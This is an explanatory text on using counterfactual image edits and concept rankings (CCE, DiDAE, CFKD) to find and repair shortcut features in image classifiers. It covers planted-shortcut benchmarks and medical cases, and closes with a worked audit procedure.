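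Blurring is a common test for adversarial noise, since it should destroy a fine pattern but leave a real change of shape intact. In the clothing dataset, 99% of images just past the boundary kept the desired class after blurring. The test therefore appears to miss some changes that Chowdhury and colleagues recognised as adversarial by eye.

A more direct check is to encode the decoded image and compare the result with the intended activations. For Chowdhury and colleagues' method, the class probability differed from the intended one by less than 3 percentage points on average. But training had minimised both this difference and the distance between the activations, so good agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for an independently trained decoder.

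Decoding the activations before editing them shows what reconstruction alone changes. Goldwasser and Hooker found that some reconstructions changed a person's profile, eyes or hair before the search began. A counterfactual from such a reconstruction should be compared with the reconstruction, not with the original photograph. With edit-friendly inversion, the unedited reconstruction always matches the original because the stored noise reproduces it, so a match doesn't show that the decoder renders edits well.

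Comparing the latent and ambient results helps locate a problem. If the edited activations flip the prediction but the decoded image doesn't, the decoder may have lost the change, the probe may be inaccurate, or the edit may have relied on activations that no image produces. If only the decoded image flips the prediction, the decoder has probably added something, unless the probe is wrong. DiDAE can't detect these cases when it ranks concepts, because it skips edits that don't flip the latent prediction. Decoding a sample of the skipped edits would show how often this happens.

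Another check is to repeat the edit with a different decoder. On CelebA, Bender and colleagues replaced their usual diffusion autoencoder with one that generates CLIP's patch tokens and then converts them to pixels. The share of flips that transferred to another classifier barely changed (84.8% compared with 84.6%), but the repair gain fell from 32.7 to 18.3. Decoders with similar flip rates can therefore produce pictures with very different content. A change that appears with only one decoder should not count as evidence about the classifier until an independent edit of the photograph confirms it.

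## Using counterfactuals to find and repair shortcuts

For most classifiers, nobody knows which cues the predictions depend on, so nobody can tell whether an explanation is correct. To create a case where the answer is known, researchers plant a shortcut by training a classifier on images in which one class always appears with a chosen cue, such as dogs with snow. They then check whether the explanation identifies that cue, which is a strong test for a method meant to find shortcuts.

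### Planted shortcuts

Abid and colleagues tested CCE, their bounded search for concepts to add or remove, on 20 classifiers with planted shortcuts. Each classifier was a pretrained ResNet-18 with a new final layer, trained on 750 photographs to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one class appeared only with a particular cue, such as snow. The classifiers learned the shortcuts, with average accuracy of 82% on images with the cue and 50% on images without it. When the class was dogs and the cue was snow, accuracy fell from 76% to 12%.

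For each classifier, Abid and colleagues collected 50 misclassified photographs that showed the affected class without the cue. They checked whether the cue was among the top three concepts.

| Method | Cue in top three | Typical rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Each concept tested alone | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| CCE on a classifier without the planted cue | 0.04 | 32 |
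| Random choice | 0.02 | 83 |

On average, CCE's joint search is barely better than testing each concept alone. It did better in six scenarios, worse in seven and equally well in seven. Nearly all of its lead comes from the scenario of dogs with chairs, where it found the cue in 98% of mistakes and the simpler test found it in 36%. Without that scenario, both methods average 94%. CCE's bounds are a stronger argument for using it, because they stop it from adding a cue that the picture already shows.

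The result for CoCoX, the fault-line method, comes from a version that Abid and colleagues wrote because the published code lacked the algorithm. They replaced CoCoX's solver with CCE's and dropped its separate lists of concepts to add and remove, so the original might have done better or worse.

In most scenarios, CCE never ranked the cue in the top three for the control classifiers, which had no planted cues. However, it ranked "water" in the top three for 66% of the bird images and "horse" for 50% of the dog images. An ordinary classifier may already associate birds with water, or the vector for "water" may capture something else that is typical of bird photographs. A high rank therefore means little without a comparison to the rank for a control classifier.

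Real shortcuts rarely appear in every training image of a class, as these did. When Abid and colleagues added the cue to only some of the affected class's images, CCE still identified it in most scenarios once the share reached about 20%. They also tested a gradual change by fading 25 pictures of Granny Smith apples to grey. SqueezeNet, the network they tested, had learned these apples only from colour photographs. As the colour faded, the CCE score for "greenness" rose and the predicted probability of "Granny Smith" fell.

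The test also depends on the cue being in the concept bank, since CCE can otherwise return only related concepts, as it did for snow and beds. A suspected cue is easy to add to a bank built from text. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, used such a bank for chest X-rays, with a method also called CoCoX that works like CounTEX. As a check, they added the name of the disease to the bank and asked which concepts would change a normal X-ray into a diseased one. The name ranked first for 98% to 100% of the images, depending on the disease. This shows that the text vectors match the classifier, at least when the classifier is a linear head on the same vision-language model that supplied the vectors. They also compared the top concepts with the signs that radiologists look for, but agreement with those signs can't reveal a shortcut,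 since a classifier that relies on one should disagree with the radiologists.

### Two medical cases

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to two medical classifiers in which they had not planted any shortcuts. The first was a ResNet-18 that classified 114 skin conditions with only 20% accuracy. Its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark skin. In the test set, the classifier misdiagnosed 24 dark-skin images of this condition. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores, so reducing it would favour the correct diagnosis. Grad-CAM++ did not reveal the problem in the two examples Abid and colleagues show.

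The second classifier detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It was trained only on frontal views from one American hospital. Abid and colleagues randomly selected 150 side views from another hospital that the classifier had misclassified, and "lateral view" received the largest negative score in all 150.

Both explanations fit the known gaps in the training data, and clinicians found them plausible. The skin result is more informative because "dark skin type" would rarely rank in the top three of 176 concepts by chance. The X-ray bank covered only two viewing angles, two other diseases, gender and age, so ranking first there is weaker evidence. Neither case had a control. Every picture showed the concept in question, so CCE's bounds always allowed its removal, and CCE might also attribute mistakes to dark skin for conditions with balanced data.

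The X-ray problem also isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, because the classifier's training data contained no side views and it hadn't learned to associate them with a diagnosis. The obvious repair is to train it on side views rather than train it to ignore a cue.

### Ranking a concept bank by flips

CCE starts from mistakes, but an accurate classifier can rely on a shortcut and make few of them. Bender and colleagues look for shortcuts in such classifiers with DiDAE, which decodes activation edits into images. They rank a whole concept bank as follows:

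1. Fit the probe to each image's concept coefficients aᵢ instead of its raw activations. The fit minimises (1/N) Σ (β · aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖₁, where yᵢ is the gap between the two class scores. Only concepts with a nonzero entry in β remain candidates.
2. Edit each candidate in every image, decode the edits that produce a latent flip, and count the verified flips among them.
3. Rank the concepts by their verified flips and show a person the images before and after each edit.

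The first step can miss a real shortcut. When two concepts nearly always occur together, an L1 fit tends to keep one and drop the other, and the dropped concept never reaches the decoder. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use it.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

A ranking of concepts shows which ones change the prediction, but not whether they should. Bumps on a toad and snow behind a dog can both change the prediction, and only someone who knows what the labels mean can judge which is a shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), turns that judgement into training data. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

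CFKD repairs a classifier in four steps:

1. Generate counterfactual images that flip the classifier's prediction. Discard any that look unlike the real data.
2. Show a teacher each image before and after the edit. The teacher decides whether the edit changed what the label means or only something else.
3. If it changed only something else, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
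4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

For example, suppose a classifier of hair colour relies on gender because nearly all the blond people in its training data are women. A counterfactual for a blond woman may turn her into a blond man, which changes the prediction to "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and labels the picture "blond". Adding it to the training set fills a gap in the data. If the edit changes both hair and gender, the result is a dark-haired man, and the data already contain many of those. The repair therefore needs edits that change one property at a time.

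In a training set of 800 images where the cue matches the class 98% of the time, only 16 images contradict the shortcut. Adding 400 edited images that contradict it raises that number to 416 of 1,200, and the cue then matches the class only 65% of the time. Adding edited images works even if the original data contain no contradicting images, whereas methods that give more weight to rare images would then have none to reweight.

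The original version also added images whose correct label changed with the edit, and gave them the new label. Later versions discard these images because they mostly resemble images that are already common.

Ordinary validation accuracy can't show when to stop, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals generated from the validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 before retraining and 80 afterwards, the classifier has moved closer to the teacher's judgement of what defines the class. The measure can't reveal a shortcut that the image generator never changes.

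Judging thousands of images one by one is slow. Each DiDAE edit comes from a known direction, so the teacher can judge one collage per direction instead. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 200 images for each combination, this replaces 6,000 decisions with 10. On the synthetic Square dataset, judging collages removed 80% of the error, compared with 79% for judging each image. On CelebA's face images, collages removed only 21%, compared with 33%. The CelebA directions separate the properties less cleanly, and a single decision accepts or rejects every image along a direction.

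### What the repairs achieved

Bender and colleagues ranked concepts and repaired the classifier in four settings. They measured average group accuracy, which weights every combination of class and cue equally.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising one number among several | Another number (planted) | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Natural surroundings | 57% | 64% |
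| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet (planted) | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Freight car or passenger car | View along railway tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The fireboat test used real photographs. A classifier trained on all of them was at least 99.6% accurate, which left nothing to repair, so Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut by keeping only the training images of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The ranking put the water jet first, well ahead of directions whose flips looked promising only in the activations. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. This is what one would expect if the repair had weakened the shortcut.

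However, this test was easier than finding an unknown shortcut because Bender and colleagues had selected the training images using the concept bank's own "water jet" direction. This guaranteed that the bank contained a direction matching the shortcut.

The freight-car case had no planted shortcut. "Tracks" and "graffiti" ranked second and third, behind a direction for the car body. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The classifier even labelled decoded images of an empty track as freight cars.

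The evidence that the classifier used the tracks is stronger than the evidence for the repair. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car alone would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, more than the reported gain of 0.8, so the improvement may come from about one photograph. The teacher was also the paper's first author, who knew the ranking's results.

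### Comparison with methods that need group labels

Most other repair methods require group labels, which give each image's class and whether it contains the cue. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the groups on which the classifier performs worst. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using an equal number of images from each group. The two ClArC methods use a concept vector for the cue. P-ClArC removes the vector's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. The table shows the percentage of the original error that each method removed.

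| Task | CFKD with DiDAE | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 2.0 |
| Crocodile or lizard | 16.3 | 10.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

CFKD did best on both tasks without group labels, but it needed supervision. For the crocodiles and lizards, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone with such a classifier could use it directly, so it only stands in for a human expert, and the result assumes that the expert would judge the edited images as well as the classifier does.

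Instead of generating images, Bender and colleagues tried removing the shortcut's direction from the activations, using linear heads on frozen encoders. This removed 53% of the error on Square and 23% on CelebA, while CFKD removed 85% and 71%. They attribute the difference to encoders that represent the same property along several directions, so that some of it remains when one is removed. A concept vector that reveals a shortcut may therefore not be enough to remove it.

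### When repair fails

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. They repaired ResNet-18 classifiers on nine versions of five datasets. For CFKD, they used an older image generator, SCE. Each version had only 800 training and 200 validation images, except for a set of ovarian follicles. In the balanced versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of each class's images. In the one-sided versions, the cue appeared in half of one class's images and 2% of the other's.

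The table gives average group accuracy for six of the nine versions, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background (balanced) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark (balanced) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender (one-sided) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
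| Tumour, hospital (balanced) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour, hospital (one-sided) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions and second in two. In the remaining version, the one-sided tumour images, it brought no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue but could not find the cause. The images looked realistic, and some edits changed the cells while others changed mainly the colour. Without a pathologist's knowledge, they couldn't tell whether an edit had turned healthy tissue into a tumour, so CFKD is hardest to fix on tasks where only an expert can act as its teacher.

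The comparison somewhat favours CFKD. Its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR normally uses images held back from training, but here it had to reuse images that the classifier had mostly memorised, so there was little left to learn from them. The study also isn't independent, because Bender helped to develop CFKD. On the follicles, CFKD's lead of 1.2 points over DFR comes from a test set of about 150 images, too few to show which method is better.

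Every method that relied on validation accuracy had trouble choosing among repaired classifiers, because the rarest groups had only two validation images each. A classifier that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such classifiers with independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%. On the follicles, Delzer and Bender used validation accuracy to choose a P-ClArC setting that scored 76.6% on the test images. The same setting would have scored 81.1% if it had fitted the concept vector with the covariance formula instead of a linear classifier.

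Group labels are also hard to get automatically. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps to find images the classifier handles in the same way. It worked well on Square. But only 20% of the faces it placed in the rare group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark belonged there, and it produced no usable groups for blond hair. In some runs it instead grouped tissue images by a black bar across the picture and faces by background colour. These may be real shortcuts that nobody planted, so even a carefully built test can have more than one right answer.

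### A worked audit

These results suggest a procedure for auditing a classifier. Suppose the classifier distinguishes dogs from other animals but misses many dogs. The numbers below are invented, and the thresholds should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

1. Measure accuracy on real photographs, separately for each class and each suspected cue. Collect at least 50 mistakes.
2. Plant a known cue in a copy of the classifier and run the whole procedure on it. If the cue isn't in the top three for most mistakes, reject everything the procedure finds until it passes.
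3. Run CCE on every mistake. Record the top three concepts, their weights and whether the prediction flips.
4. Repeat the search on a control classifier trained on different images of the same classes, and again on the original with concept vectors fitted from new examples.
5. Add or remove each leading concept in 40 photographs and run the unmodified classifier on them. Do the same with an irrelevant concept. Record the flips and anything else that changed in the pictures.
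6. Show the edited pairs to someone who knows the subject but not the ranking, and ask whether the label should change.
7. Retrain with the edited images whose label should stay the same. Retrain a second copy with equally many images edited along an irrelevant direction, to see how much any extra data would help.

The first five steps might produce these records:

| Record | Snow | Car | Fence |
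|---|---|---|---|
| In the top three, out of 50 mistakes | 41 | 14 | 22 |
| The same for the control classifier | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| The same with refitted vectors | 39 | 13 | 20 |
| Flips in 40 edited photographs | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Flips with an irrelevant concept | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Car" should be rejected because it ranks almost as high for the control classifier and editing it rarely affects the prediction. "Fence" passes every check on the activations, but the predictions don't flip on the edited photographs. If the fences are clearly visible in those photographs, "fence" should be rejected too, because the effect exists only in activations that no photograph seems to produce. If the decoder failed to draw the fences, the finding can't be confirmed or rejected until someone tests real photographs of dogs with and without fences.

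"Snow" passes, and the shortcut is worth repairing if the expert agrees that adding or removing snow doesn't change whether the animal is a dog. Suppose accuracy on 200 new photographs of dogs without snow then rises from 55% to 72%, but only to 57% in the copy trained with irrelevant edits. The standard error of a 17-point difference between samples of this size is about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10 photographs, the standard error would be about 21 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance. The engineer should also check accuracy on dogs in snow and on the other animals, and keep the old classifier if the weakest group has become worse, even if the average has improved.
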